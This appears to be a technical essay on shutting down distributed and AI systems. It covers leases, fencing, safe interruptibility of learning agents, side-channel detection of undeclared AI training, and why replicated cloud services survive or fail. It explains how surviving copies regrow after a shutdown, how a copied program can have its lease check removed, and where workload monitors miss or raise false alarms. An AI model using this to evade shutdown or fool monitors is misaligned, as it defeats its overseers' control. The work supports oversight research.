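Suppose a company broadcasts a stop order to 10,000 machines, each of which stops with probability 0.999, independently of the others. The expected number still running is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. The probability that all of them stop is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%, so at least one will almost certainly keep running.

Sending the order again helps a great deal if the failures are random losses in the network. The chance that a given machine misses both orders is then one in a million, and the probability that all 10,000 stop rises to 99%. But if ten machines missed the first order because someone had cut their network cable, they will miss the second as well.

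Failures may also have a common cause. Suppose the order passes through a single relay that works with probability 0.999, and every machine that receives the order stops. The expected number of survivors is again ten, but now either all the machines survive or none do.

| Stop order to 10,000 machines | Expected number still running | Chance that all stop |
|---|---|---|
| Sent once, independent failures | 10 | 0.005% |
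| Sent twice, independent failures each time | 0.01 | 99% |
| Sent once, through one relay that may fail | 10 | 99.9% |

Whether surviving machines matter depends on what they can do without the rest. Ten surviving copies of the editor could serve about a thousandth of its users, and technicians could switch them off by hand. If the machines instead ran an AI model in groups of eight, a group might be able to answer requests only when all eight were working. If each machine's failure to stop is independent of the others, the probability that all eight machines in a given group stay on after the shutdown order is 0.001^8, or 10^−24. The operator could be practically certain that none of the 1,250 groups was still answering requests, even with about ten machines still on.

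A shutdown fails if even one surviving copy of the program can start it on other machines. If the number of running copies doubles every hour, ten survivors become 10,000 in about ten hours, and one survivor takes a little over thirteen. Reducing the survivors from ten to one delays the regrowth by little more than three hours. An operator therefore gains far more by removing the last copy than by removing the thousands before it, because any copy left running can spread again.

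### Permission that expires

An operator can avoid delivering 10,000 stop orders by making each machine's permission to run expire. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed this kind of expiry for a different purpose, to let workstations keep local copies of files from a central server without using out-of-date versions. When a workstation fetches a file, it also receives a lease of, say, ten seconds, during which the server won't change the file without the workstation's approval. After that, the workstation must check with the server before using its copy again. If someone wants to change the file and a leaseholder doesn't respond, the server doesn't need to know whether the workstation is dead or slow, because it can wait for the lease to run out.

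The same idea works for permission to run a program. A 60-second lease could operate as follows:

1. The machine notes the time on its own clock and sends a request to a lease server.
2. If the operator still wants the system to run, the server grants 60 seconds, counted from the moment the machine sent the request.
3. The machine runs until its own clock shows that those 60 seconds have passed.
4. Well before then, it sends another request, and a new grant starts a new 60-second count from that request.
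5. If no new grant arrives in time, the machine stops.

To stop the system, the operator tells the server to stop granting leases and waits. Let r be the time at which a machine sent its last successful request, and g the time at which the server granted it. Suppose the machine's clock may run up to 200 parts per million slow, which is about 17 seconds a day. It then counts 60 seconds in at most 60 / (1 − 0.0002) = 60.012 seconds of real time. The lease therefore ends by r + 60.012 seconds, which is no later than g + 60.012 seconds because r ≤ g. This limit doesn't depend on the number of machines or require any stop message to reach them.

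Because the machine counts the minute from its request, a grant delayed in the network for an hour has already expired when it arrives. If the machine counted from the grant's arrival, the delayed grant would let it run for a minute long after the operator thought it had stopped.

Gray and Cheriton allow for delay by giving the leaseholder a shorter term than the server uses:

t_c = max(0, t_s − (m_prop + 2m_proc) − ε)

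Here t_s is the server's term, t_c is the holder's term, m_prop is the time a message spends in the network, m_proc is the time a machine takes to send or receive it, and ε is an allowance for disagreement between clocks. A slow clock at the holder or a fast clock at the server is dangerous, because either can lead the server to treat a lease as finished while the holder is still using it. The clocks can show different times of day, provided their drift rate has a known limit. If the server's clock may itself run 200 parts per million fast, the operator should wait until it shows about 60.024 seconds.

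The disadvantage is that lost messages can now stop machines that should be running. Suppose each machine tries to renew its lease every 15 seconds, and each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.999. A lease runs out only if three attempts in a row fail, which has a probability of one in a billion. Each machine makes 5,760 attempts a day, so lost messages would wrongly stop one of 10,000 machines about every 17 days. A broken lease server would be worse, because it would stop all of them within about a minute. The company could instead run five lease servers and require each machine to obtain grants from three. To stop all the machines, the operator would then need to turn off at least three lease servers, which is much easier than reaching 10,000 machines.

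Renewals need not add much network traffic. Using a mathematical model and measurements of one workstation's file use, Gray and Cheriton calculated that ten-second leases on unshared files would produce 4.5% more server traffic than leases that never expired. Renewing permission to run would involve a different pattern of messages, but each renewal is only a short request and reply.

### Processes that act after their lease has ended

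A program may still act after its lease has ended. Suppose an AI agent that makes payments checks its lease with one second left, finds it valid and prepares to send a payment. The operating system then pauses the agent for five minutes, perhaps to move its virtual machine to other hardware. When the agent resumes, it sends the payment without checking the lease again. The programmer could add another check just before the payment, but a pause could still fall between the two.

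Engineers deal with this by fencing, which means making other machines refuse requests from a process that no longer has permission. For example, each payment request could carry the expiry time of the agent's lease, and the bank's server could reject requests that arrive after that time. Another method gives every new lease a higher number than the last, and the receiving machine rejects any request whose number is lower than the highest it has seen. Numbering works well when a new leaseholder replaces an old one. In a complete shutdown, no replacement sends a higher number, so the receiving machines need an expiry time or a direct instruction to refuse everything.

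According to Chandra and Toueg, Isis, a toolkit for building distributed systems, removed any process suspected of having crashed from all its groups, even if the process was still working. The rest of the system then treated it as crashed. Each mistake removed a healthy process, and too many mistakes could shut the whole system down. Isis therefore used long time-outs, of more than ten seconds in the version current at the time.

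Fencing takes away a process's authority but leaves it running, so it can still affect any machine that doesn't check that authority. A separate circuit that cuts the power when the lease expires also stops a paused process, along with everything else on the machine.

A lease works only if the program obeys it or something else forces the program to stop. An intruder who copies the program can delete the instructions that check the lease, and the copy will then run without a lease. Some researchers therefore propose putting the check into the hardware, using chips that stop working unless their authorisation is renewed.

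### Interrupting agents that learn from each other

Stopping one machine can also change what programs on other machines do, if those programs learn from experience. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns to prefer those that bring the most numerical reward. If an interruption reduces its reward, the agent may learn to avoid situations where people interrupt it. In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied how to prevent this for a single agent. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) extended the problem to several agents. It describes installing a kill switch as "no technical challenge" and addresses only what the agents learn when the switch is used.

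In the paper's example, Adam and Bob ride in self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in front. Each car receives a reward for arriving quickly and a small penalty for being too close to the car ahead. Adam often takes control and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely. When Adam sees snow on the road, he is afraid to brake, even though his brakes still work. Bob's car learned this behavior from the interruptions of Adam's car and was never interrupted itself, so applying a single-agent method to each car separately would not solve the problem.

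El Mhamdi and colleagues call a group of agents safely interruptible if it meets two conditions. The agents must keep trying every action in every situation, however often people interrupt them, and what an agent learns from an action in a given situation must not depend on how likely interruptions are.

Q-learning, a standard method, satisfies the second condition if every agent can see what all the others did. It values an action by adding the immediate reward to the value of the best action available next, even if a person then interrupts and the agent does something else. If driving on is worth 10 and braking is worth 2, Q-learning always uses 10. A related method, SARSA, uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, so if people make the agent brake half the time, the average is 6 and the agent learns to avoid that situation.

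If agents can see only their own actions, Q-learning fails too, because an agent may attribute the effects of another agent's interruption to its own behaviour. El Mhamdi and colleagues solve this by signalling to the agents whenever an interruption occurs, so that they can leave those experiences out of their learning.

The first condition means that if an operator might try to interrupt every agent at every step, the agents must sometimes ignore the interruption to keep exploring. One schedule in the paper makes an agent obey at step t with probability 1 − c/log t, where c is a constant. With c = 1 and natural logarithms, the agent would still ignore about 7% of interruptions after a million steps. El Mhamdi and colleagues designed this schedule for the worst case and expect that practical systems could use a faster one. This schedule is suitable only for training in which an ignored interruption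 does no harm, not for an emergency stop, which should not depend on the agent's own choice of action.

### Shutdowns that are only partly complete

Critch and Krueger warn that stopping most of a group of cooperating AI systems can be worse than stopping none. This applies to both broadcasts and leases, because a broadcast may leave a few machines running indefinitely and a lease may stop some machines up to a minute before others. Databases have a similar problem when they record a transaction at several sites, because the sites' records are briefly inconsistent. If a payment system stops during that time, money may have left one account without yet reaching the other.

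Suppose one AI agent in a chemical plant opens valves to keep production going, and another closes them when the pressure rises. Stopping both leaves the valves where they are, but stopping only the closing agent leaves the other opening valves with nothing to correct it. If each agent independently obeys a stop order with probability 0.999, the chance that exactly one stops is about 0.2%, while the chance that neither stops is one in a million. Almost every failed shutdown therefore leaves exactly one agent running, and in half of those cases it is the one that opens valves.

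Leases can ensure that the opening agent stops before the closing agent without the operator having to confirm the first stop. The operator could instead wait for proof that the opening agent had stopped, but its silence would not be proof. If the opening agent has a 60-second lease, the closing agent has a 120-second lease, and the server stops granting both at the same moment, the opening agent stops within 60.012 seconds. If the closing agent renews every 15 seconds and its latest renewal succeeded, it keeps working for at least another 105 seconds or so.

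The server should also refuse to renew the opening agent's lease unless the closing agent's lease has at least as much time left. Otherwise, a broken cable to the closing agent would eventually stop it while the opening agent kept renewing its lease. This rule doesn't prevent every partial stop. If the closing agent crashed just after a renewal, its lease would still appear valid, and the opening agent could work alone for up to two minutes.

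## Experiments on telling from outside what a machine is running

An operator who wants to stop one program and leave the others running must know which machines are running it. Even if company records are wrong and a machine's memory is encrypted, the operator can measure the current the machine draws, the heat it gives off and the data it sends over the network.

Such measurements might reveal the class of work a machine is doing, the particular AI model it is running, or the purpose of the work. The classes in most of these experiments are training an AI model, inference (running a trained model to answer requests), and everything else. Rice's theorem rules out a perfect general test of what programs do, but it does not settle how well measurements can sort the programs people actually run. In experiments, researchers have identified the class of work with high accuracy and have often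 picked out the model from a short list, but they have not identified the purpose.

### Why a running program leaves physical traces

A processor contains billions of tiny switches, and each uses a little energy when it changes state. That energy comes from the power supply and ends up as heat. A standard formula gives the chip's power draw:

P = αCV²f + P_static

Here f is the number of clock ticks per second, V is the voltage, and C is the capacitance of the circuits, meaning how much charge they take up per volt. The activity factor α is the fraction of that capacitance that switches in a given tick, and P_static is the power the chip draws even when nothing switches. α depends on which circuits are in use, so it differs between programs and changes as a program runs. Encrypting a machine's memory hides the data from the operator, but the chip still draws current to process it.

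Different programs can also draw the same power. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, point out that some operations use more energy than others, so a machine can use the same energy to do many low-energy operations or a few high-energy ones. From measurements on NVIDIA A100 chips, they conclude that power readings alone put only a weak limit on how much undeclared computing a machine could have done. Identifying the class of work is a different problem, because an observer can also use how the current changes over time.

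Network traffic has patterns too. Many AI services send an answer piece by piece as the model produces it. Encryption hides the words, but anyone watching the connection can still record the size, direction and timing of each packet of data.

Researchers usually train a classifier to identify programs from such traces. They record many programs, label each recording, and reduce it to a few dozen numbers called features, such as the share of the signal below a certain frequency. Most of the experiments here use a random forest, a set of hundreds of decision trees. Each tree classifies a recording through a series of yes-or-no tests on its features, and the forest combines the results. The classifier measures only how closely a new recording resembles the labelled ones, and it always assigns one of the existing labels, even to a program unlike any of those recorded.

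### Seventeen language models on one chip

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) took measurements from one NVIDIA H200, a GPU (the type of chip that runs most large AI models). They clamped a Rogowski probe, which picks up the magnetic field of a changing current, around the GPU's auxiliary power cable. They made five-second recordings at about 10 million samples a second. The machine's software doesn't have to report anything for this to work, but someone must be able to reach the cable.

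The researchers used seventeen open-weight language models, whose weights anyone can download, with between 4 billion and 21 billion weights each. They recorded each model ten times during inference and ten times during each of three kinds of training, which gave 680 recordings. Another 250 recordings came from twenty-five workloads unrelated to AI models, including sorting, copying memory and idling, for a total of 930.

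The classifier used one random forest to detect whether a recording showed an AI model running, then a second to distinguish training from inference. To test the method on unfamiliar models, Gargiulo and Kulp split the models into five groups, trained the classifier on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every group. The classifier was right for 97% of recordings. Because 510 of the 930 recordings were of training, a classifier that always output "training" would have been right for 55%.

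They also reported a macro F1 score of 0.955, which is harder to inflate by favouring the commonest class. For each class, precision is the share of recordings given that label that deserve it, and recall is the share of recordings deserving the label that receive it. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A class's F1 score is high only if its precision and recall are both high. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the three classes' F1 scores, so inference counts as much as training despite having a third as many recordings. The classifier that labels every recording "training" has a precision of 0.548 and a recall of 1 for that class, giving an F1 of 0.71. It scores zero for the other two classes, so its macro F1 is 0.24.

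Twenty-two of the thirty features described how the signal was spread over frequencies, and eight described how its strength rose and fell. None depended on the absolute size of the current. Training stood out mainly because of how it changes a model's weights. A training step runs the model on some examples (the forward pass), works out how each weight should change (the backward pass), and then makes those changes (the optimizer update). Inference has only the forward pass. During the update, the chip probably spends much of its time waiting for memory, so the current becomes quieter and its mix of frequencies changes.

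Almost all the signal from AI work was below 20,000 cycles per second. When Gargiulo and Kulp cut the sampling rate by a factor of 256, accuracy was still about 95%, so a much slower recorder might work nearly as well.

These are real measurements, but they come from one chip running one workload at a time. The inference recordings also covered only models processing input text, whereas a chat service spends much of its time generating answers. In another 680 recordings, Gargiulo and Kulp disguised training in four ways. Their improved detector caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, even when the disguise was new to it, but it was much less reliable on the fourth until they added another test.

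### Whether the results carry over to other chips

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested more hardware, making 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA GPU, from a laptop chip to machines with eight data-centre GPUs. They used nine measurements that the chips report about themselves once a second, including power, temperature, clock speed and memory use, instead of attaching a probe.

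Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It detected 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. When they trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, accuracy on undisguised work stayed above 99%. Classifiers trained on only one GPU model did less well, and accuracy sometimes fell below 50% when that model was a consumer chip and the test was on a data-centre chip. The results depend on nobody having tampered with the readings, which pass through software that the machine's operator or an intruder may control.

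In *HAWC-Leak*, Chowdhury, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied a small circuit board that combines several kinds of processor, including an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. They measured the board's power use while it ran one of three cryptographic programs, ran a small image-processing network, or sat idle. They trained a classifier on about 10,000 recordings of each activity, and it correctly identified all the test recordings, about 100 per activity.

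The classifier got all 100 recordings right, but one that was wrong 3% of the time would still do so about once in twenty attempts. Chowdhury and colleagues warn that the classifier may have learned the peculiarities of their set-up. The experiment used real hardware, but the hardware was far smaller than a data-centre GPU. The experiment also did not test several programs running at once. Some recordings came from a chip that held two accelerators (circuits built for one kind of task), but only one was ever computing.

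### Checking a machine against its declared work

An inspector may not need to recognise every possible program if the operator has declared what a machine will run. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one H200 GPU running a small language model of 168 million weights, using 23.4 hours of supply-current recordings. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and idling. Kimpson fitted an isolation forest only to recordings of declared work. This program makes random cuts through the data and gives a recording a higher score if the cuts separate it easily from the rest, so work unlike the declared recordings scores higher.

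The isolation forest flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, although it had no examples of training to learn from. Kimpson then ran it as a continuous monitor, which raised an alarm when three of five successive windows looked unusual. It caught all 188 episodes of training during declared inference, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. The shortest episode lasted about five seconds.

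The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the machine was idle for all but about half an hour. It raised no alarms while the model was generating text, but half an hour is too short to show that false alarms are rare. The result is statistically compatible with as many as six false alarms an hour.

An alarm from this monitor indicates undeclared work, which may or may not be training. When the chip did undeclared work unrelated to AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. The monitor also needs complete and trustworthy recordings of the declared work. When Kimpson left prompt-reading out of the recordings, the isolation forest flagged every window of prompt-reading. When the recordings came from a single session, 29% of text generation from other days was wrongly flagged. Faulty recordings can also make the monitor miss training, so inspectors would need to test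 it with known examples.

Kimpson also rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier from their published recordings and tested it on the new ones. One version mislabelled 2.4% of the prompt-reading windows as training, and another, which had also learned from disguised training, mislabelled all of them. These false alarms came from ordinary work on the same type of chip, so high accuracy in one laboratory does not guarantee a low rate of false alarms elsewhere.

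### A power meter for a whole data centre

Putting a probe on every cable would be a large undertaking in a data centre with thousands of GPUs. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked whether a single meter measuring the whole facility's power could detect a large training run. They used simulated power traces, so their results are predictions about what a real meter would record.

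When many GPUs train one model, they alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, and their combined power rises and falls with that cycle. Inference has no such steady rhythm in the simulation, because requests keep joining and leaving the queue. The rhythm of training can drift as parts overheat or slow down, so the method has to follow it. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames and searches for the sequence of frequencies k₁, k₂, ..., k₃₆ that gives the highest score:

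V = (1/36) × [Σ L(k_j, j) − Σ |k_j − k_(j−1)|]

L(k, j) measures how strongly frequency k stands out in frame j. The other sum subtracts one point for every one-sixteenth of a cycle per second that the frequency changes between neighbouring frames. A slowly drifting rhythm therefore scores higher than random peaks that jump between frequencies.

The method detected at least 96% of undisguised large training runs when the alarm threshold was set to give false alarms on 1% of five-minute traces without such a run. The meter had to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. The simulation gave one large job 90% of the AI workload's peak power and ran several smaller training jobs in the background, so the method tests whether the dominant job is training.

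The training half of the simulation is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues devised the inference half themselves and have not checked it against a real facility. They stress that the method detects a regular rhythm, which other repetitive work could also produce. If each five-minute check had a 1% chance of a false alarm, there would be about three false alarms a day. By combining the evidence from a whole day, they reduced the number to three in 2,000 simulated days.

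### The class of work, the model and the purpose

The power experiments described so far identify a class of work or a departure from declared work. Other researchers have tried to identify the model itself. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) used changes in a GPU's power and temperature, read through an ordinary user account on the machine, to work out details of a language model's design, such as its layers. *PAGE404* (2026) also used a program on the same machine as the model, which timed delays in moving blocks of memory. A classifier trained on one cloud provider's machines picked the right model out of twenty 72% of the time on another provider's machines, compared with 5% for guessing.

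An outside observer can identify a model more accurately from its network traffic. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, ran ten language models on their own server and recorded the encrypted traffic from 60,000 exchanges. Their classifier identified the model with 97.7% balanced accuracy, which is the average of its success rates for the ten models. But it had examples of all ten and had to choose one of them, so it would also give an altered or unfamiliar model one of the ten names.

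The same researchers came closest to identifying purpose. They sorted prompts into six categories, such as mathematics and code generation, with 76.7% accuracy. For groups of AI agents working together, they identified which of ten kinds of task the group was doing with up to 90.7% accuracy. These categories still describe the work rather than its purpose, since code generation may produce a payroll system or a computer virus. Similarly, Chowdhury and colleagues could recognise encryption from a chip's power draw, but could not tell whether it was for protection or for ransom.

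Even an operator who identifies the model perfectly might not know which copy to stop. If an intruder steals a model's weights and runs them on the same type of machine and in the same way as the company does, both copies may leave the same traces. The operator would need other information, such as who rented the machine, to tell them apart.

### How many alarms would be false

Accuracy figures can also be misleading when the target is rare. Suppose an operator has 10,000 machines, 10 of which run the program to be stopped. A test gives the right answer 97% of the time, both for machines that run the program and for machines that don't. On average, it flags 9.7 of the 10 target machines and wrongly flags about 300 of the other 9,990. About 97 of every 100 alarms are therefore false.

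In general, if a fraction p of machines runs the target and the test is right with probability a on both kinds, the share of alarms that are false is

(1 − p)(1 − a) / [(1 − p)(1 − a) + pa]

With a = 0.97, the result depends heavily on p:

| Share of machines running the target (illustration) | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 3% |
| 1 in 10 | 22% |
| 1 in 100 | 75% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 97% |

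The laboratory experiments resemble the top of this table, since more than half of Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings were of training, while a search for one program in a large cloud resembles the bottom. If 1 machine in 1,000 runs the target, the test can wrongly flag only about 0.1% of the other machines for half the alarms to be genuine. Rahman and Tajdari measured a rate of 3.06% for their classifier.

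If the operator cut the power to every machine that triggered an alarm, about 300 machines that were not targets would stop. There would also be a 26% chance that at least one of the ten targets was still running, if the test's errors are independent.

Testing the flagged machines again helps if the errors are random. Requiring two alarms would then reduce false alarms from about 300 to 9, though it would raise the chance of missing at least one target to 46%. But if the test misclassifies a certain kind of ordinary work as the target, as Kimpson's rebuilt classifier did with prompt-reading, retesting will repeat the error.

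An operator can reduce false alarms by narrowing the search first. If account records show that the ten targets are among 100 machines, the share of alarms that are false falls from 97% to 22%. The operator could also order a broader shutdown, such as stopping all AI training, which is closer to what the experiments can detect but would halt legitimate training too.

The harm a false alarm does also depends on the response to it. Kimpson compares alarms to anomalies in nuclear inspections, which lead inspectors to investigate but do not by themselves prove a violation. A false alarm that sends a technician to check a machine wastes some time, whereas one that automatically cuts the power could take a hospital's records offline.

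## How large online services are replicated, and how they go down anyway

Companies that run large online services expect to lose machines every day, so they design each service to keep working when a machine stops. This design also prevents anyone from shutting the service down by switching off one machine at a time. Yet large services do go down, sometimes worldwide and for most of a day. Operators often publish reports explaining what failed, and these are good evidence on whether keeping many copies in many places makes a system hard to stop.

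### From a web address to a backup

Suppose a company runs its document editor on machines it rents from a cloud provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. When a user opens the editor, the browser looks up its IP address in the Domain Name System (DNS), a worldwide directory that matches web addresses to IP addresses. Several DNS servers hold each entry, so losing one server doesn't prevent the lookup. The company can also edit the entry to send users to machines at a different site.

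The IP address usually leads to a load balancer, which passes each request to one of the replicas. The load balancer regularly checks whether each replica responds, and it stops sending requests to any that doesn't.

The provider groups its data centres into zones, each with its own power, cooling and network connections. A region is a group of zones in the same area, such as Google's three zones in London. Replicas in several zones protect the editor against a fire or power cut in one building, and replicas in several regions also protect it against a flood or fault that affects all of London. This protection costs money because the surviving machines need enough spare capacity to take over the work of the lost ones.

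The users' documents need copies too. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts*, an older report from Amazon's cloud business, describes a database that splits each table over many servers and keeps several copies of every part. Many databases accept a change only once a majority of copies have recorded it, so that two disconnected parts of the network can't accept conflicting changes. With 2f + 1 copies, such a database survives the loss of f copies but stops accepting changes when it loses f + 1, so a database with three copies stops accepting changes when it loses two.

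Replication doesn't protect against mistakes. If a faulty program empties a document, the replicas copy the empty version within seconds. So companies also keep backups, older copies stored separately, preferably in another building. A backup can't keep the editor running, but the company can use it to restore the documents later.

The control plane, which users never deal with directly, assigns programs to machines. Killing replicas achieves little because the control plane replaces any that fail.

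### What happens when someone kills a replica

Kubernetes is a widely used control plane that anyone can download and run. It starts programs in units called pods, and each replica of the editor would normally be one pod. The operator declares what should be running, and programs called controllers repeatedly check that declaration against what is running. Kubernetes' documentation page *Controllers* compares this to a thermostat, which turns the heating on or off to bring a room closer to the temperature a person has set.

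Suppose the operator declares that ten replicas of the editor should run:

1. The operator submits a record called a ReplicaSet, which contains the number ten, a label for finding the editor's pods and a template for making new ones.
2. A controller counts the pods with that label, finds none and requests ten.
3. A scheduler chooses a machine for each pod, and an agent on that machine starts it.
4. Someone deletes one of the pods.
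5. The controller counts nine, compares this with the declared ten and requests another pod from the template.
6. The scheduler chooses a machine with room for the new pod, and the agent there starts it.

Kubernetes' *ReplicaSet* explains that the controller replaces pods lost for any reason, including machine failure. The controller doesn't distinguish an accident from an attempt to shut the editor down.

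If an attacker deletes one pod every second and a replacement takes five seconds to start, about five of the ten pods will be missing at any moment. The editor slows down but stays up. To keep all ten down, the attacker would have to delete two pods a second, each as soon as it started, for the whole shutdown.

An operator can instead change the declared number from ten to zero. The controller then finds ten pods too many and deletes them all. *Updating a ReplicaSet*, part of a book on Kubernetes, recommends this for temporarily shutting down every copy of a program, because the record remains and the operator can restore the old number at any time. If someone then starts a pod with the editor's label and no other controller owns it, the ReplicaSet takes it over and deletes it as surplus. The editor therefore stays stopped until somebody changes the number or starts a copy under another label.

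The operator has to change the right number, though. Usually a higher-level record called a Deployment manages the ReplicaSet, and if the operator changes only the ReplicaSet, the Deployment's controller changes it back. An autoscaler, which adjusts the number of replicas to demand, may also have a minimum of three, in which case it raises a declared count of one to three. It leaves a count of zero alone, because Kubernetes treats zero as an instruction to suspend the autoscaler. Some companies also run a program that restores all these records from a master file.

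Destroying the control plane would not stop the editor either. Kubernetes has an option to delete a ReplicaSet but leave its pods running, though nothing then replaces pods that fail. An order from the control plane also cannot reach a machine that has lost its network connection but still has power. The agent on that machine keeps the old pods running, while the control plane, which no longer receives updates from them, may start replacements elsewhere.

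### Why more replicas don't protect a shared part

Replicas protect a service only against failures that don't affect all of them. Suppose the editor runs in n zones, each of which is down for a fraction p of the time, independently of the others. All the zones also rely on one shared part, such as a DNS entry, which is down for a fraction s of the time. If any one zone can carry the whole load, the fraction of the time for which the editor is down is

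U = 1 − (1 − s)(1 − pⁿ) ≈ s + pⁿ

With three zones that are each down 1% of the time, pⁿ is one in a million, or about 32 seconds of downtime a year. Going from three zones to ten would remove almost all of those 32 seconds, but a shared part that is down 0.1% of the time would still add nearly nine hours a year.

Zones aren't fully independent either. According to a tracker from the company Control Plane, cited in Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026), lightning disturbed the voltage at a Microsoft site on the US west coast in May 2026. The cooling failed, and the rising temperature forced shutdowns in two zones. The tracker counted 18 major outages at four large providers between January and 10 November 2026.

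Shared parts are hard to avoid. The replicas run the same program, so one bug can crash them all, and they usually take their settings from the same place. Someone also has to be able to update them, and the system that delivers updates can send a faulty one to every replica.

### Five outages that began in a shared part

On 4 October 2021, engineers at Facebook ran a command during routine maintenance that disconnected the company's data centres from its backbone, the private network that links them. A checking tool should have blocked the command but had a bug. Facebook's DNS servers were set to withdraw themselves from the internet if they lost contact with the data centres, and they all did so. Browsers could then no longer find Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp. The engineers' remote tools relied on the same network, so the company had to send people to the data centres, where security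 measures slowed them down.

Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 began in Service Control, the software that checks whether each request to Google's services has permission and is within its quota. Service Control runs separately in every region, but all the regions receive the same policies. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), an incident page from Google's customer Ventrata, reproduces Google's report. Two weeks before the outage, Google added a feature with a bug that would crash Service Control if a policy contained blank fields. Google installed the feature one region at a time as a precaution, but no policy triggered the bug during that process. When someone later added a policy with blank fields, it reached every region within seconds, and Service Control crashed, restarted and crashed again around the world. The outage affected Spotify and some of Cloudflare's services, among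 others, according to TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage* (2025).

The AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 occurred in northern Virginia, one of AWS's busiest regions. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* (2025) traces it to the DNS entry for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. One program, the Planner, regularly lists the load balancers that should receive the database's traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, run in different zones and write these lists into the DNS. One Enactor checked that its list was newer than the one in use but was then long delayed. Meanwhile, another Enactor installed a much newer list and began deleting old ones. The slow Enactor then overwrote the new list with its old one, and the other Enactor deleted that old list during its clean-up, which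 left the entry with no addresses.

The slow Enactor failed in the same way as a payment agent that checks its lease, pauses, and then pays without checking again. AWS ran three Enactors so that the system would survive the loss of one, but this failure could happen only with at least two running.

Cloudflare carries traffic for millions of websites and filters out attacks. On 18 November 2025, a change to the permissions on one of its databases caused a query to return duplicate entries. This doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare uses to recognise automated visitors and sends to all its machines every few minutes. The program that reads the file crashed because the file exceeded the program's fixed size limit. The sites affected included Canva, Politico and the outage tracker Downdetector (Axios, 2025).

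Microsoft's outage on 12 and 13 November had the widest reported reach of any in 2026, and *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists it first. It affected Outlook, Teams and other services that rely on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email system. British police forces could not receive online crime reports, and Financial Express cites an estimate of $300 million to $500 million in insured losses. According to *Can businesses rely on cloud services after Microsoft's global outage?* (Khaleej Times, 2026), Microsoft attributed the outage to a problem from an earlier network upgrade that surfaced after a later network change. During the recovery, servers that engineers had restored became unresponsive again when traffic returned. Microsoft had not published its full report by 16 November, so the cause is less certain than in the other four cases.

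| Outage | Shared part | Duration | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, October 2021 | Backbone network | About 6 hours | All its services, worldwide |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Policy data for Service Control | Under 2 hours in most regions, about 3 in the slowest | All regions |
| AWS, October 2025 | DNS entry for a database | Nearly 3 hours for the database, 14.5 in all | One region, plus services elsewhere that relied on it |
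| Cloudflare, November 2025 | A file sent to every machine | About 3 hours for most traffic | Worldwide |
| Microsoft, November 2026 | Exchange Online and its network | Reports range from over 12 hours to about 24 | 74 countries and territories |

The June 2025 durations come from Google's first account, which TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025) copied. For the Microsoft outage, Reuters reported more than 12 hours, while CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) gives about 24 hours and also gives the number of countries.

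Keeping copies in several regions protected customers from some of these outages but not others. During the AWS outage, customers with copies of their database tables in other regions could still use them, although updates to and from Virginia lagged. Customers with everything in Virginia could not reach their tables. Copies in other regions did not help Google's customers in June 2025, because the faulty policy had reached every region. Uptime Institute's *Cloud availability improved in 2025* (2026) makes the same distinction and adds Microsoft's Azure cloud to the providers that had outages across several regions in 2025. ITPro's *The Microsoft Azure outage explained* reports that a single configuration error caused one of these Azure outages, which lasted eight hours.

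### Services that were down while their machines kept running

These outages don't by themselves show that a widely replicated system can be stopped, because users call a service "down" when they can't use it, even if its processes are still running. Facebook's data centres kept their power during its 2021 outage, though their consumption fell by tens of megawatts because the machines had little to do. The service was unreachable everywhere, but R(t), the number of its processes running at time t, was far from zero.

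Virtual machines that were already running in Virginia stayed healthy throughout the AWS outage, according to AWS, but customers could not start new ones for hours. A week-long calculation begun the day before could have lost nothing, provided it didn't use the database. BTW Media reports that the main failure at Google in June 2025 also did not directly affect existing infrastructure.

During the outage, AWS's leases on its physical servers began to expire, but the virtual machines already on them kept running. A subsystem called the DropletWorkflow Manager holds a lease on each server and must check in every few minutes to keep it, and those checks relied on the failed database. The leases only give the control plane permission to manage a server, so AWS couldn't start new virtual machines on a server whose lease had expired. An operator who wanted machines to stop when they lost contact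 with the control plane would need leases that give the machines permission to run.

A service can still lose machines it cannot replace while its control plane is down. AWS's data-analysis service, Redshift, automatically replaces a machine whose temporary credentials expire before they are refreshed. During the outage, Redshift tried to replace some machines but could not start new ones, and AWS finished restoring the affected customers' systems only the next morning. How long other services would last without replacements depends on how often their machines fail and whether they need anything that expires, such as credentials.

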